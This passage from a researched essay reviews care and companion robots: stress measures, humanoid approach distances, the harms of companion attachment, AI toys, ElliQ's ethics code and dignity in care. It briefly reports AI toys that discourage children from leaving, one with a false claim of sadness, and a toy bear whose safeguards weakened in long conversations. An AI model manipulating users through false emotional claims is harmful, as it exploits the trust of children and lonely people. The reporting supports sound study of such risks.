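Noise also contributes. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, asked 41 people what had influenced their decision to stop an approaching humanoid, and 29 chose its sound. Only distance (39) and speed (35) came up more often.

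An erratic failure can combine several of these causes, as when Hobbit made sudden, unexplained trips out of its docking station. A robot that stops moving when it fails is less useful but probably much less frightening.

### How do researchers measure stress?

Skin conductance is a common measure of stress, which activates the sweat glands and makes the skin conduct electricity slightly better within seconds. This quick response helps researchers find the moment that caused the stress. In *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of wearable robotic limbs, conductance consistently rose when the limbs entered the space close to the body. Participants perceived more risk at that moment than while the limbs were carrying out the task. A designer who looked only at an average over the whole session could easily miss this. But sweat also increases with excitement and effort, so skin conductance alone can't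 identify fear.

Heart rate has the same weakness. It tends to rise under stress, while heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, tends to fall. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) found both changes when a humanoid guided older people on a walk, and interpreted them as a slight increase in stress compared with a baseline phase. Walking also raises the heart rate, so the size of the effect depends on what people were doing during the baseline. The study also measured distance and found that participants used more of the sideways room the arm allowed when they linked arms with the robot than in the other conditions, which suggests some reluctance that a heart monitor couldn't detect.

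Researchers can use questionnaires to ask people how a robot made them feel. The widely used Godspeed questionnaire includes a scale for perceived safety alongside scales for qualities such as likeability. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) used it with 15 people who touched a robot arm that pulled away, and added statements such as "I would feel comfortable working near this robot". People answer afterwards, when a brief fright may have passed, and some may rate the robot favourably out of politeness. Many care robots are meant for people with dementia, who may not be able to answer at all.

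In a 2024 abstract on the *relationship between acceptance of collaborative robots and stress*, 25 people did an assembly task with a robot at low and high speed. At high speed they believed they could work faster and be more productive, but they also experienced a higher workload. A company that asked workers only about productivity would therefore pick the more demanding setting.

### From factory arms to humanoids

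Much of the early evidence comes from Japanese research on factory robots. In *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators*, Kato and Arai used physiological measures to study people who worked beside an industrial robot on assembly tasks. The participants' emotional stress increased when the robot approached faster or worked closer to them. It also increased when the researchers supplemented written instructions with voice guidance and a light pointer, so extra information can burden people as well as help them.

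The same group turned its results into design advice. In *Assessment of operators' mental strain induced by hand-over motion*, Fujita, Kato and Arai favoured speeds below 500 millimetres per second, or a path that does not run straight at the person, for a robot that hands parts to a worker. They also advised telling workers the speed beforehand. In 2010 Arai and colleagues also recommended keeping industrial robots more than 2 metres away from people. That distance is reasonable in a factory, but a care robot has to come closer to hand someone a glass of water.

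A robot can also reduce stress by planning its movements around the person. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people do a shared task with two versions of a robot. The baseline version always took the shortest path, and the adaptive version took the person's movements into account. With the adaptive robot:

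- the distance between person and robot was 15.1% greater;
- people finished the task 5.57% faster;
- the robot spent 17.3% less time idle;
- people reported feeling safer and more comfortable.

These results show that a robot can make people comfortable without working more slowly. They do not establish whether people felt safer because of the extra distance or because the robot got in their way less often.

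Gao and colleagues' 2026 experiment is more relevant to care robots because it used a humanoid that walked towards a seated person. The robot was 1.18 metres tall and approached from the front at 0.4 metres per second. Participants clicked a mouse to stop it when it was as close as they found comfortable. Each person did this eight times, with the robot holding its arms in four different positions in a narrow and a wide room. The experiment measured distances from the centre of the chair to the robot, so the gap between the person and the robot was smaller than the reported distances.

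| Arm position | Forward reach | Average stop, narrow room | Average stop, wide room | Distance that satisfies 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm | 88 cm |
| Flexed | 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 118 cm |
| Extended | 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 126 cm |
| Straight out | 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

People stopped the robot 31 to 36 centimetres farther away when its arms were straight out than when they were down. The arms added 45 centimetres, so on average the robot's hands ended up closer to people than its torso had with its arms down. In the last column, however, the difference is 59 centimetres, which is more than the arms added. The more cautious participants may have been reacting to the posture itself as well as to the space it took up. Gao and colleagues say that they can't separate these two effects with their design.

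The experiment also shows why one measure of stress is not enough. In the narrow room, 36 of the 41 participants felt more constrained by the robot and their pupils were wider, but they did not stop it detectably earlier. A robot that relied only on stop commands would have treated both rooms as equally comfortable. Pupil size could also mislead. In the wide room, pupils were slightly wider when the robot's arms were down than when they were straight out, although people rated arms down as the most comfortable position, perhaps because they let the robot come closer with its arms down and so watched it for longer.

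### Turning a finding into a requirement

Suppose a designer wants a robot to bring an older man his tea without alarming him. The requirement "Do not frighten the user" is too vague to test. The averages in the table look like a convenient substitute, and the designer might use them to require that a robot with its arms straight out stop 98 centimetres away.

Setting the robot to stop at the average distance would be a mistake. When its arms were in that position, participants stopped it before it reached 110 centimetres in about 36% of approaches, so a robot that continued to the average distance would have come too close at least that often. The people who most need protection from fright are those who need more distance than average.

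Gao and colleagues use a percentile instead. For each arm position, they find the distance at which 20% of the recorded stops had already happened, so the robot would be too close in only 20% of cases. They then calculate a plan in which the robot approaches with its arms out, halts at 147 centimetres, lowers its arms and continues to 110 centimetres. They expect only 7.8% of people to stop it at that distance with its arms down. Nobody has tested how people react when a robot halts in front of them and lowers its arms, which could itself be alarming, and a robot carrying tea can't lower its arms.

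A stopping distance does not limit how quickly the robot gets there, so the designer also needs a speed cap. *Cobot Motion Planning Algorithm for Ensuring Human Safety Based on Behavioral Dynamics* describes a factory version, which lowers the robot's maximum speed as it gets closer to a worker's limbs and combines this with a mathematical model of psychological pressure. A simple cap for the tea robot could be:

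v_max = (d − d_stop) / T

Here d is the current distance, d_stop is the stopping distance for the robot's present posture, and T is the minimum time the robot should leave before it would reach that point. If T is two seconds, an illustrative value, a robot with its arms down has a speed limit of 1 metre per second at 2.88 metres, 0.5 metres per second at 1.88 metres and 0.1 metres per second at 1.08 metres. If it holds its arms straight out, the limit at 1.88 metres falls to about 0.2 metres per second. A tester can check these values with a tape measure and a video camera.

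The formula's reliability depends on its numbers, which came from a narrow group of participants. They were 18 to 44 years old, with an average age under 25, and came mainly from a university community. They were sitting down, expected the robot and could stop it with a button. An older man who wakes from a nap to find a humanoid walking towards him has none of these advantages. Gao and colleagues warn against treating their distances as fixed thresholds for everyone.

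Choosing 80% is also a value judgement. In a care home with 40 residents like the participants, it would leave about eight uncomfortable. Hutler and colleagues argue that such trade-offs are political questions over which engineers have no special authority, so society should settle them through democratic institutions.

Dinh, Oguz and colleagues (2019) note in *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* that safety and comfort may differ between people and between tasks, which is a good reason not to rely on a single limit. A robot could start at a distance that suits the most easily frightened residents and come closer only when invited. For the man with the tea, it could stop where he can see it, say that it has brought his cup and wait for him to call it over. This takes longer, and a resident who cannot speak would need another way to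 invite the robot or send it away.

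## When does a companion robot harm the person it comforts?

A companion robot's main task is to keep someone company, usually by talking to them. It can harm even a person who is not afraid of it, because the harm comes from the relationship. Slowing the robot down or keeping it at a distance reduces fright but does nothing to prevent this harm.

Suppose the older woman who lives alone gets a companion robot. It greets her every morning, asks how she slept and tells her that it missed her. She looks forward to this and feels less lonely. The same behaviour could also harm her in five ways:

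| Harm | Benefit that comes with it | Sign that the harm has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the robot's feelings | Conversation feels warm and natural | She puts the robot's supposed needs before her own |
| One-sided attachment | Comfort and company | She trusts the robot more than its abilities justify |
| Dependence | Help with routines and decisions | She follows its suggestions even when she would rather not |
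| Loss of human contact | Less loneliness | She and her family call or visit each other less often |
| Grief when the robot goes | Months or years of company | Her distress lasts long after the robot has gone |

A companion robot's harms and benefits can look the same to an observer. A woman who talks to her robot every evening may depend on it or may simply enjoy it. Relying on the robot isn't harmful in itself. *From Pixels to Principles* (Boch, 2025) distinguishes autonomy, which means acting on one's own values, from independence. If the woman wants the robot to remind her to take her tablets, she has given up some independence but no autonomy.

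### Does a comforting robot deceive people?

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow made the best-known case against companion robots in a 2006 paper on the care of older people. They argued that people want others to care about them, not merely to believe that somebody does, and that a robot can supply only the belief. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (2020), van Maris, Zook and colleagues report a related concern from Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey that an assistive robot's social behaviour often does not match what it can do. Van Maris and colleagues add that a robot's looks or manner can deceive people even if its designers never intended it.

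Applied to the woman and her robot, the argument has four steps:

1. The robot comforts her by behaving as if it cared about her.
2. It does not care about her.
3. Its behaviour comforts her only because she believes that it cares.
4. It is wrong to comfort someone by means of a false belief.

One reply is that users rarely hold the false belief. Van Maris and colleagues asked 14 older adults whether Pepper, a humanoid robot they had met eight times, was emotionally deceptive. Eleven said no, mainly because they thought of it as a machine or a tool.

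The defence that users know a companion robot is a machine is weaker than it looks. Torras notes in *Ethics of Social Robotics* that people who know this still tend to respond as if the machine had some consciousness and purpose, and that response may even be part of how it comforts them. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (2026), a meta-analysis, describes a study of a voice assistant in which lonelier people were more likely to greet the device as they would a person. People who greeted it this way then tended to become less lonely. But the greeting doesn't prove they believed the device understood them, since many people say good morning to a cat without expecting it to understand.

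Another reply is that some deception occurs but is not wrong. Doctors have used placebos, and Torras points out that human carers sometimes simulate affection to improve a patient's well-being. On this view, the woman's comfort is real even if the robot's affection is not. The comparison with carers is limited, because a tired nurse who forces a smile can still notice that her patient looks ill and act on it, while a robot that sounds equally concerned may detect nothing. Torras suggests that deception may be acceptable if it benefits the deceived person and betrays no trust. This is a sensible test, but somebody has to find out whether the person benefits.

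The argument works more clearly against particular claims a robot makes, such as "I missed you", than against companion robots in general. Of the positions Torras describes, Sullins' fits this conclusion best, because it would allow companion robots but limit how they simulate emotions. Levy expects many people to fall in love with robots and regards this as normal, while Bryson thinks artificial companions should be servants that people can switch off whenever they like.

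Controlling what a robot says will not prevent every false belief about it. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* discusses "dishonest anthropomorphism", a mismatch between a robot's abilities and what a person assumes about them. A soft voice or a pet-like body can be enough to cause this mismatch. Advertising can cause it too. In an experiment, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used a script that compared talking to language models, the programs behind most chatbots, with talking to a close friend who truly cares. Presenting the models as companions changed the mental capacities that people attributed to them.

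### Who becomes attached?

Van Maris and colleagues tested whether the worries about deception and attachment are justified in practice. A Pepper robot told residents of two retirement villages about the Seven Wonders of the World, twice a week for four weeks. Its emotive version spoke faster and higher to express happiness and slower and lower to express sadness, and it moved its head and arms to match. Ten people had four sessions with each version. The other four, a control group, met only the neutral version.

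The emotive behaviour made little measurable difference. People who had met both versions saw Pepper as more of a social being than the control group did, and agreed more with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper". But their overall attachment did not differ significantly. Attachment was mostly low to medium and did not grow over the four weeks.

Two people, however, were highly attached at the first measurement and stayed that way. Both were in the group that met the emotive robot. They were also two of the three people in the study who called Pepper deceptive, and all three found the deception acceptable because a more machine-like robot would have been less pleasant. If this pattern holds in larger groups, people can become attached to a robot even when they recognize the deception, so the reply that users aren't fooled addresses only part of the problem.

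Highly attached participants also trusted Pepper more, averaging 3.75 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.75 among those with low attachment. One group had only two people and the other had five, so the result justifies a larger study but not a firm conclusion.

The low average attachment is only mildly reassuring. Each session lasted five to eight minutes, so nobody spent much more than an hour with the robot, and most of that time was a lecture. Thirteen of the 14 participants were married or in a relationship and said they were not lonely. Critics worry most about people who are widowed, isolated or living with dementia, whose robots talk to them every day.

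### Less lonely, but with the same number of visitors

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025), a newer trial, studied people much closer to that description. It recruited 73 people in and around Tokyo who lived alone and felt lonely. Their average age was 82, and almost all were women. Half received a talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks, while the others waited for one.

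Loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 points without it, on a scale from 20 to 80. The 3.1-point difference is statistically significant but small. Murayama and Takase had planned their trial around a difference of 7 points, which they considered meaningful. Psychological well-being improved by 1.9 points more than in the control group on a 25-point scale, but depression did not improve detectably.

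Participants left voice messages for BOCCO emo, and trained human operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote the replies it spoke. The women were therefore partly talking to people, and they said this made the conversations feel authentic. Murayama and Takase expect similar results from automatic robots because users of those robots report similar experiences. That seems optimistic, since the Sparrows' central objection is that a robot has nobody behind it who cares.

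The trial also counted contact with friends, neighbours and relatives, which is the most direct evidence on whether a robot displaces human contact. Contact stayed at about 37 occasions a month in both groups. However, the estimate is imprecise and compatible with a loss or gain of up to about eight occasions a month, or roughly a fifth.

Human contact could decline in two ways. The user may find the robot easier company than people and stop making the effort, which Torras calls the "lotus eater" problem. Or her family may visit less because the robot seems to be taking care of her. The second danger is easy to overlook because the user's own behavior hasn't changed. Four weeks is probably too short for either habit to develop.

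The Sharkeys acknowledged that a robot might also bring people together by giving them something to talk about. A few comments from the Tokyo trial support this. One woman introduced BOCCO emo to her friends, and another enjoyed talking through it to her daughter and grandchildren. But of the 42 points the researchers identified in participants' comments, only five concerned such contact, while 17 concerned emotional support.

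*Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026), a follow-up analysis of the same trial, reports that loneliness fell further among people who had little social contact beforehand. The analysis had no comparison with a period without the robot, so the researchers treat it as a source of hypotheses. If the pattern is real, it is awkward for designers because the people who gain most from a companion robot have the fewest other people to turn to if they become dependent on it.

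Other recent findings are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, in which loneliness, social isolation and depression decreased in the group with a care robot. Another study tested a doll-like robot called Hyodol and found reductions in loneliness and depression that were not statistically significant. The review also covers interviews in London and Osaka, where people liked the idea of a robot companion but worried that it would replace human contact.

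### Toys that say they are friends

Children may find it harder than adults to tell whether affection is real or performed. In a project described in the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* (2026), researchers filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy that uses generative AI to hold conversations. Children hugged it, kissed it and told it they loved it. The researchers acknowledge that this may simply have been imagination, but they still worry about a one-sided bond with a toy that, in one early-years practitioner's words, children "think loves them back, but doesn't".

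Gabbo's answers caused a different problem, which was a lack of comfort. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it asked the child to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard, said it was a happy little bot and suggested a new topic. The reply about guidelines could hardly mislead a child about the toy's feelings, but a child who confides in the toy and gets no comfort may also go without support from an adult.

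Slightly older children were more sceptical. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, gave Gabbo and two similar toys to eight children aged 6 to 11. The children at first treated the toys as social beings, such as a peer or an authority. When conversations broke down, they began to test and provoke the toys rather than walk away. This is some protection against false belief. However, the children already knew the adult researchers well and worked with them in small groups, so a child alone in a bedroom may respond differently.

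Some AI toys press children to stay. NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* reports that the American consumer organisation PIRG tested four AI toys in 2025. Two of them at times discouraged testers from leaving, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData. Hot Air's *Don't Buy the AI Powered Toy for Your Kids for Christmas* (2025) reports that when a tester asked a robot called Miko 3 how it would feel if they left, it answered, "I would feel very sad if you went away". This is much worse than a friendly voice because it makes a false claim about the robot's feelings to keep a child playing.

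Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) tested Miko 3 and two other toys and rated the overall risk "unacceptable", partly because of features designed to create emotional attachment. A warning in the manual about attachment will not achieve much if the manufacturer wants the toy to create it.

### What one company tells its developers

The companion-robot maker Intuition Robotics says it wants to avoid building such attachment at the expense of other people. Its robot, ElliQ, has no face, looks like a desk lamp, and sits on a table next to a touch screen. Berlinger's August 2026 preprint reproduces the company's code of ethics in full and describes how ElliQ applies it.

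ElliQ may:

- talk in a friendly, human way, as long as it remains clear that it is a robot;
- make suggestions without being asked and encourage healthier behaviour;
- promote a goal that a caregiver proposes, once the user has agreed to it;
- keep track of medication, tell a caregiver that the user feels unwell and offer to set up calls.

It must not:

- pass itself off as human or deceive users about its nature;
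- use the relationship to sell them further products and services;
- replace their relationships with other people;
- share their data without explicit and specific permission;
- gain access to their financial data, even if they ask it to.

To prevent over-reliance, the code also requires ElliQ to create opportunities for contact with others and to limit how often it starts a conversation each day. The daily limit is more useful than a general promise to support well-being because a tester can count the conversations, although the code doesn't specify a number.

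The company's founder had drafted the first principles in 2016, before the product existed, and the team revised them as difficult cases came up. One case was whether a caregiver who pays for the robot should have a claim on what it records. The team called this a question of the robot's loyalty and decided that the user controls the data. Another was how human ElliQ should seem. The team rejected the Turing test as the wrong goal for developers, because in that test a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. This decision influenced both the robot's appearance and the rule against deception.

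For enforcement, the team preferred a shared code to an internal "ethics police" that would approve every feature. That probably makes ethics feel less like paperwork, but it leaves no separate group inside the company that can stop a profitable feature that breaks the code.

Several of the rules are open to interpretation. ElliQ's unprompted suggestions follow the user's wishes "when possible", but the code does not define when it is impossible. The code also forbids deception about the robot's nature without specifying whether "I missed you" would count. A more detailed guide to what ElliQ would never say or do is internal and unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the robot against it.

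Two of the preprint's authors contributed to the company's documents. One of them is the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, and the accounts of the hard cases come largely from an article he wrote. The preprint is therefore good evidence of what the company intends, but it analyses documents and does not test whether ElliQ follows them or whether users become less dependent as a result.

### What happens when the robot goes away?

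A companion that relies on its maker's servers can stop working for reasons unrelated to its user, but none of the code's six principles covers the end of the service. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its companion robot for children, would soon stop working. Withdrawing a product is sometimes right, as when FoloToy withdrew the teddy bear that PIRG had tested, after PIRG reported that some of the toys discussed sexual topics. Even then, a child who already loves the toy may not understand why it is being taken away.

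Researchers know little about how people take such a loss. In van Maris and colleagues' study, four of the 14 participants said they would miss Pepper. Two of them had scored low on attachment, so the questionnaire would not have identified them as at risk. Van Maris and colleagues suggest that older adults may not be distressed when such a robot breaks or leaves, but they infer this mainly from the low attachment scores. In the Tokyo trial, participants answered the final questionnaire when staff collected the robot, so if a lonely woman felt better that day but much worse two weeks later, the trial would have recorded only the improvement.

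Longer use probably makes withdrawal harder. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026) followed five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. After 18 months, four of them wanted to keep the robot, although standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. They enjoyed talking to it, which is a benefit in its own right. But a company that judged the robot only by those scales could decide it was useless and take it from people who still wanted it.

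### Which safeguards have been tested?

Disclosure is the simplest safeguard. ElliQ reminds users that it is a robot, especially if it detects confusion. These reminders should help correct false beliefs but may do less to reduce attachment, since Pepper's two most attached users had recognised its emotions as deceptive. People with dementia may also forget the reminder, so a single notice during set-up would not be enough for them.

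Van Maris and colleagues' comparison of the two versions of Pepper comes closest to testing limits on emotional behaviour. It found no significant difference in overall attachment, but it had so few participants that it could easily have missed one. The versions also differed in voice and gestures, and the study did not test claims such as "I love you too". The Cambridge researchers recommend limiting how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. Gabbo's reply about guidelines shows how badly a crude limit can turn out. A toy could instead answer a sad child with "That sounds sad. Let's tell your mum". It would then make no claim about its own feelings and would bring in someone who can help.

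Testers would need to hold long conversations to check such a limit. According to Hot Air, the safeguards of Kumma, a toy bear in PIRG's test, weakened the longer a tester talked to it. Giving children control over a toy's character would not guarantee that it keeps to the limit either. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), in which children designed AI versions of their own toys, notes that their choices do not fully determine how the toy behaves.

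The evidence for having robots encourage human contact is weaker than the popularity of the practice suggests. In one trial, the robot BOCCO emo carried messages between participants and their families, but participants' total contact with other people did not rise. The trial did not test the messages separately from the rest of the service. The preprint on ElliQ does not report whether the robot's suggestions to call a friend lead to more calls, or whether users become less dependent on the robot when it initiates contact less often.

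Planned endings are the least developed safeguard. Van Maris and colleagues gave each participant a photograph of themselves with Pepper, along with the experimenter's contact details in case they wanted to see the robot again. The researchers considered this ethically essential but did not compare it with other ways of ending the interactions. A manufacturer could also give users months of notice, keep the robot's basic functions working without company servers, and involve a relative before the last day.

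A trial could test several of these measures at once. Researchers would give the same robot to two groups of people who live alone. In one group, the robot would start fewer conversations and regularly suggest calling a friend. The researchers would count calls and visits for a year, including those the family starts. Then they would collect the robots, with proper notice, and a month later ask everyone how they were.

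## What does it take to treat a user with dignity?

Treating someone with dignity means treating them as a person whose worth equals everyone else's. A robot can fail to do this without injuring, frightening or deceiving anybody. Suppose it gently washes an older man in bed while the door to the corridor is open. The man has dementia and doesn't notice the people walking past.

"Dignity" here can refer to the man's inherent worth, how others treat him, or his sense of dignity. Nothing anyone does to him can reduce his worth. That worth entitled him to a closed door, so the treatment was still wrong. His sense of dignity, which includes his self-respect and his impression of how others see him, is probably unharmed because he noticed nothing.

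Conversely, a woman may feel ashamed of her walking frame even though everybody treats her well. Laitinen and colleagues find such shame hard to defend, because needing help is a normal part of life, but they still want designers to support people's self-respect. A user's contentment or shame therefore doesn't prove how well a robot treats them.

### Kant's and Nordenfelt's kinds of dignity

The idea of inherent worth owes much to the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that a person has dignity rather than a price, and that one must always treat a person as an end and never merely as a means. Because of the word "merely", a care home may buy a bathing robot partly to save staff time, provided the robot also serves the residents. But if the home bathed residents at five in the morning because the robot was free then, and ignored their objections, it would be using them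 merely as a means.

Kant attributed this worth to rational beings, which is awkward in dementia care. Laitinen and colleagues describe a rival view, in which dignity comes with being human, so people who have lost mental capacities keep all of it. They leave the question open and start from the equal worth of all human persons. A robot must therefore not lower its standards when it classifies somebody as confused. It also must not treat a resident worse because of, say, her religion. Such discrimination is a particular concern with robots run by language models.

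Some kinds of dignity vary from person to person. *Dignity* lists those that depend on virtue, rank or composure, such as the bearing of someone who copes well with poverty. A care robot can ignore these, because residents are entitled to a closed door even if they are rude.

A robot also cannot ignore what the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt called "dignity of identity", another variable kind of dignity. It is the self-respect people have as individuals with their own autonomy, integrity, history, future and relationships. Illness, old age and other people's behaviour can all damage it. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen contrast it with *Menschenwürde*, the German term for the inviolable worth of every human being. If a robot always dresses a retired headmaster in jogging trousers because they are the easiest to pull on, his *Menschenwürde* is intact, but his dignity of identity may well suffer.

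### What does robotic care have to recognise?

A robot cannot work out what to do at bath time just from the idea that people have inherent worth. Laitinen and colleagues make the idea more specific by naming three aspects of people that must be recognised in care: they are vulnerable and have needs, they are agents who decide and act, and they are subjects of experience who think and feel.

Each aspect includes a prohibition and a requirement to provide support. For robots, these are "ought-to-be" norms rather than duties. Care must not harm people, block their choices, or suppress their thoughts and feelings. It must also meet their needs, help them carry out their choices, and engage with their thoughts and feelings.

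Breaking one of the prohibitions is a violation of dignity, and failing to give the support is neglect. Testers should look for neglect as well as violations, because it is easier to miss. For example, an incident log would probably record that a robot scalded someone, but not that it washed her in silence every day for a year.

How well a robot meets these demands also depends on who else is involved. Laitinen and colleagues distinguish care by a robot, care by a nurse who uses a robot, and care through a robot that someone operates from elsewhere. Their main points can be put like this:

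| What care recognises | Care by a robot | Care by a nurse with a robot | Care through a teleoperated robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability and needs | Can meet physical needs but cannot give human contact | Can make treatment safer, but the nurse may cause pain or anxiety with the robot | Can meet some needs, but the operator may miss a smell or the state of the flat |
| Agency | Can strengthen and motivate people but cannot offer real interaction | Can help people take part in their treatment or prevent them from doing so | Can encourage people but may offer instructions instead of action |
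| Thoughts and feelings | Can stimulate people but cannot truly recognise them | Can free the nurse to attend to feelings or make the person seem like an object | Can give lonely people real conversation, but with less than full human contact |

Care by a robot alone is the most troubling arrangement. Laitinen and colleagues distinguish taking care of someone, which includes washing and feeding her, from caring about her, which requires empathy. They expect robots to manage many care tasks but not to have empathy in the foreseeable future. They conclude that care by robots alone amounts to neglect, although this matters less if the person has plenty of human company elsewhere.

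Amanda Sharkey imagined what such neglect could look like. An old lady who has had no human visitors for days sits stroking a robot seal. A humanoid robot brings her a tray of food, tries to chat about the weather, encourages her to eat everything and leaves. She tells the seal that it, at least, gives her life some meaning.

A common reply is that robots should ease carers' work, not replace carers. Laitinen and colleagues add that the old lady's situation could be even worse today, with no seal and a busy nurse hurrying in with the tray. This fairly describes some care homes, but it sets a low standard for the robot. If the humanoid saves the nurse ten minutes, the home could ask her to spend them with the old lady.

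Patients and carers may also judge the same robot differently. Laitinen and colleagues describe a pilot study in which a nurse used a remote-controlled robot with a stethoscope to check older adults' health. The patients felt as if the nurse were present, but nurses were frustrated that they could not touch them.

A person can receive help and still be recognised as an agent. In one study that Laitinen and colleagues discuss, a care-home resident who could not move around on her own kept her closets in order by telling a visiting friend how to organise them. A robot could, in principle, do the friend's part, and the resident would still be in charge as long as the robot followed her idea of order.

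People may also want to help others. A girl-like robot called Alice asks older people for favours, such as opening a window, so that they can be the helper. This could restore a role that many lose in old age, but if Alice doesn't need the window open, their usefulness is partly an illusion. Laitinen and colleagues therefore prefer that people and robots work together to encourage such activity.

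### Should a robot lift a patient?

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to lift a patient from her bed into a wheelchair. Sharkey and the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe would assess it in different ways.

Sharkey draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's version of the capability approach, which assesses a person's situation by what they are actually able to do and be. Zardiashvili and Fosch-Villaronga (2020) explain in *“Oh, Dignity Too?” Said the Robot* that, for Nussbaum, everyone should reach a threshold level of every capability. In her view, people have equal worth, but some cannot reach the threshold without help, so the state must make sure they get it.

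A lifting robot does well by this standard if it enables the patient to get to the toilet or join the others for lunch. It also never snaps at her out of tiredness or stress, which Sharkey considers an advantage over human carers. But Sharkey thinks many people would consider the patient's life unacceptably impoverished if robots did most of the caring and left her without human company.

Van Wynsberghe looks at the activity of lifting itself. *Designing Robots for Care* (van Wynsberghe, 2012) proposed care-centred value-sensitive design, which aims to stop care robots from impeding the values of care and patients' dignity. It builds on value-sensitive design, a method for considering ethical values throughout a technology's development. Critics had objected that the older method gave no basis for deciding which values count.

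Van Wynsberghe takes hers from the work of the care ethicist Joan Tronto. As *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* explains, Tronto divides care into four phases, each with its own value:

- caring about someone requires attentiveness;
- caring for them requires responsibility;
- giving care requires competence;
- receiving care involves responsiveness.

The patient has an active part in the last phase, because a carer has to find out how the patient responds before concluding that the care was good.

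*Service robots, care ethics, and design* (van Wynsberghe, 2016) sets out the steps. Before the robot arrives, researchers visit the ward and record how lifting actually works, who does what, how the four values show in it, and anything that goes badly. They then describe the robot's abilities and appearance, work out how the same lift would go with it, compare the two versions and recommend changes. They can repeat the steps with each new prototype.

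*When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) describes lifting a patient as both a means to an end and a practice. As a means to an end, the lift moves the patient safely from bed to wheelchair at a certain angle, speed and force. As a practice, it is also a moment when the nurse makes eye contact, checks the patient's neurological and physical condition and earns the trust she needs to be honest about her symptoms and take her medicine. A robot could therefore meet every specification for speed and force and still make the patient's care worse.

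Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe consider both descriptions legitimate. One patient may want a machine to help her into her wheelchair so that a stranger doesn't have to hold her, while another values the nurse's company. They find Sharkey's capability approach too narrow for such disagreements, because the first patient can reasonably prefer the machine whether or not it develops her capabilities or promotes her dignity. They would generally let the patient choose, though they accept that a nursing home cannot satisfy every preference.

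This seems right, but people must actually be able to choose. Once a care home has paid for lifting robots, it has a financial reason to use them on everyone. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe warn about this and want a human carer to remain available to those who refuse the robot.

Designers can sometimes avoid the conflict by dividing a task between a robot and a person. Nurses who collect urine samples from children in chemotherapy risk exposure to toxic drugs. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe a hypothetical robot that collects the sample from the toilet instead. The nurse must confirm that she is present before the robot enters the bathroom and again when it comes out. She then decides what happens to the sample, so she remains responsible for it.

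Lifting is harder to divide because the nurse's touch is part of the lift. *Experimental investigation of a powered lifting assistance device introducing direct touch* (2025) evaluates a device that assists the carer while keeping her in direct contact with the person she lifts. The four physical therapists and eight people without experience who tested it liked this idea, but their approval is weak evidence of what frail patients would want. The device recognised the carer's intentions with just over 70% accuracy, which is not good enough for lifting someone who could fall.

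Van Wynsberghe's method has had little testing. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reported in 2024 that its researchers knew of no empirical study that had followed the method. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) tried to make it usable in robotics.

### Does "dignity" add anything?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept and argued that ethicists could delete the word without losing any content. *Dignity* tests this on a study of older people who wanted robots to detect falls, clean and remind them about medication. The study linked these tasks to "maintaining independence and dignity", and the benefit is still clear without "and dignity". Steven Pinker adds that people mostly use the word to condemn whatever gives them the creeps.

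The words "autonomy", "safety" and "privacy" don't cover every case of indignity, though if Macklin is right, engineers should use them and drop "dignity". Suppose a robot feeds a man with advanced dementia in a dining room. It ties a bib round his neck, says "Here comes the aeroplane" and makes the other residents laugh. The food is safe, and he seems content. Nobody has overridden his choices, and the other residents could already see him eating. Yet the robot has humiliated him by treating him as a baby in front of them.

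Macklin could reply that "humiliation" is a good name for this wrong. For a written requirement, she would be right, since "do not talk to adults as if they were babies" is much easier to check than "respect dignity". But equal worth explains why the humiliation is wrong even though the man doesn't feel it. It also gives designers a reason to look for wrongs that a checklist of autonomy, safety and privacy would miss. *Dignity* partly supports this reply, because it calls the word suitable when how others see a person affects her self-respect.

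The vagueness of dignity is a separate problem, which the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also faced in the 1940s. Zardiashvili and Fosch-Villaronga recount that no single theory of human rights could satisfy all the drafters. Jacques Maritain proposed that they first agree on which practices to prohibit, such as torture, and only then use dignity to justify the list. A design team whose members disagree about Kant can likewise start by agreeing on what the robot should not do, such as make aeroplane noises at a grown man.

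### A dignity score for a robot

Wilson and Tickle-Degnen chose a more mathematical approach and represented one part of dignity, autonomy, as a number. Their example is a robot that helps someone sort pills into a grid. It works in four steps:

1. **Estimate the need.** The robot considers how much progress the person is making, how long ago she last made any, how much help she needed recently and whether she signals that she needs help. The signal may be a request or just a confused look.
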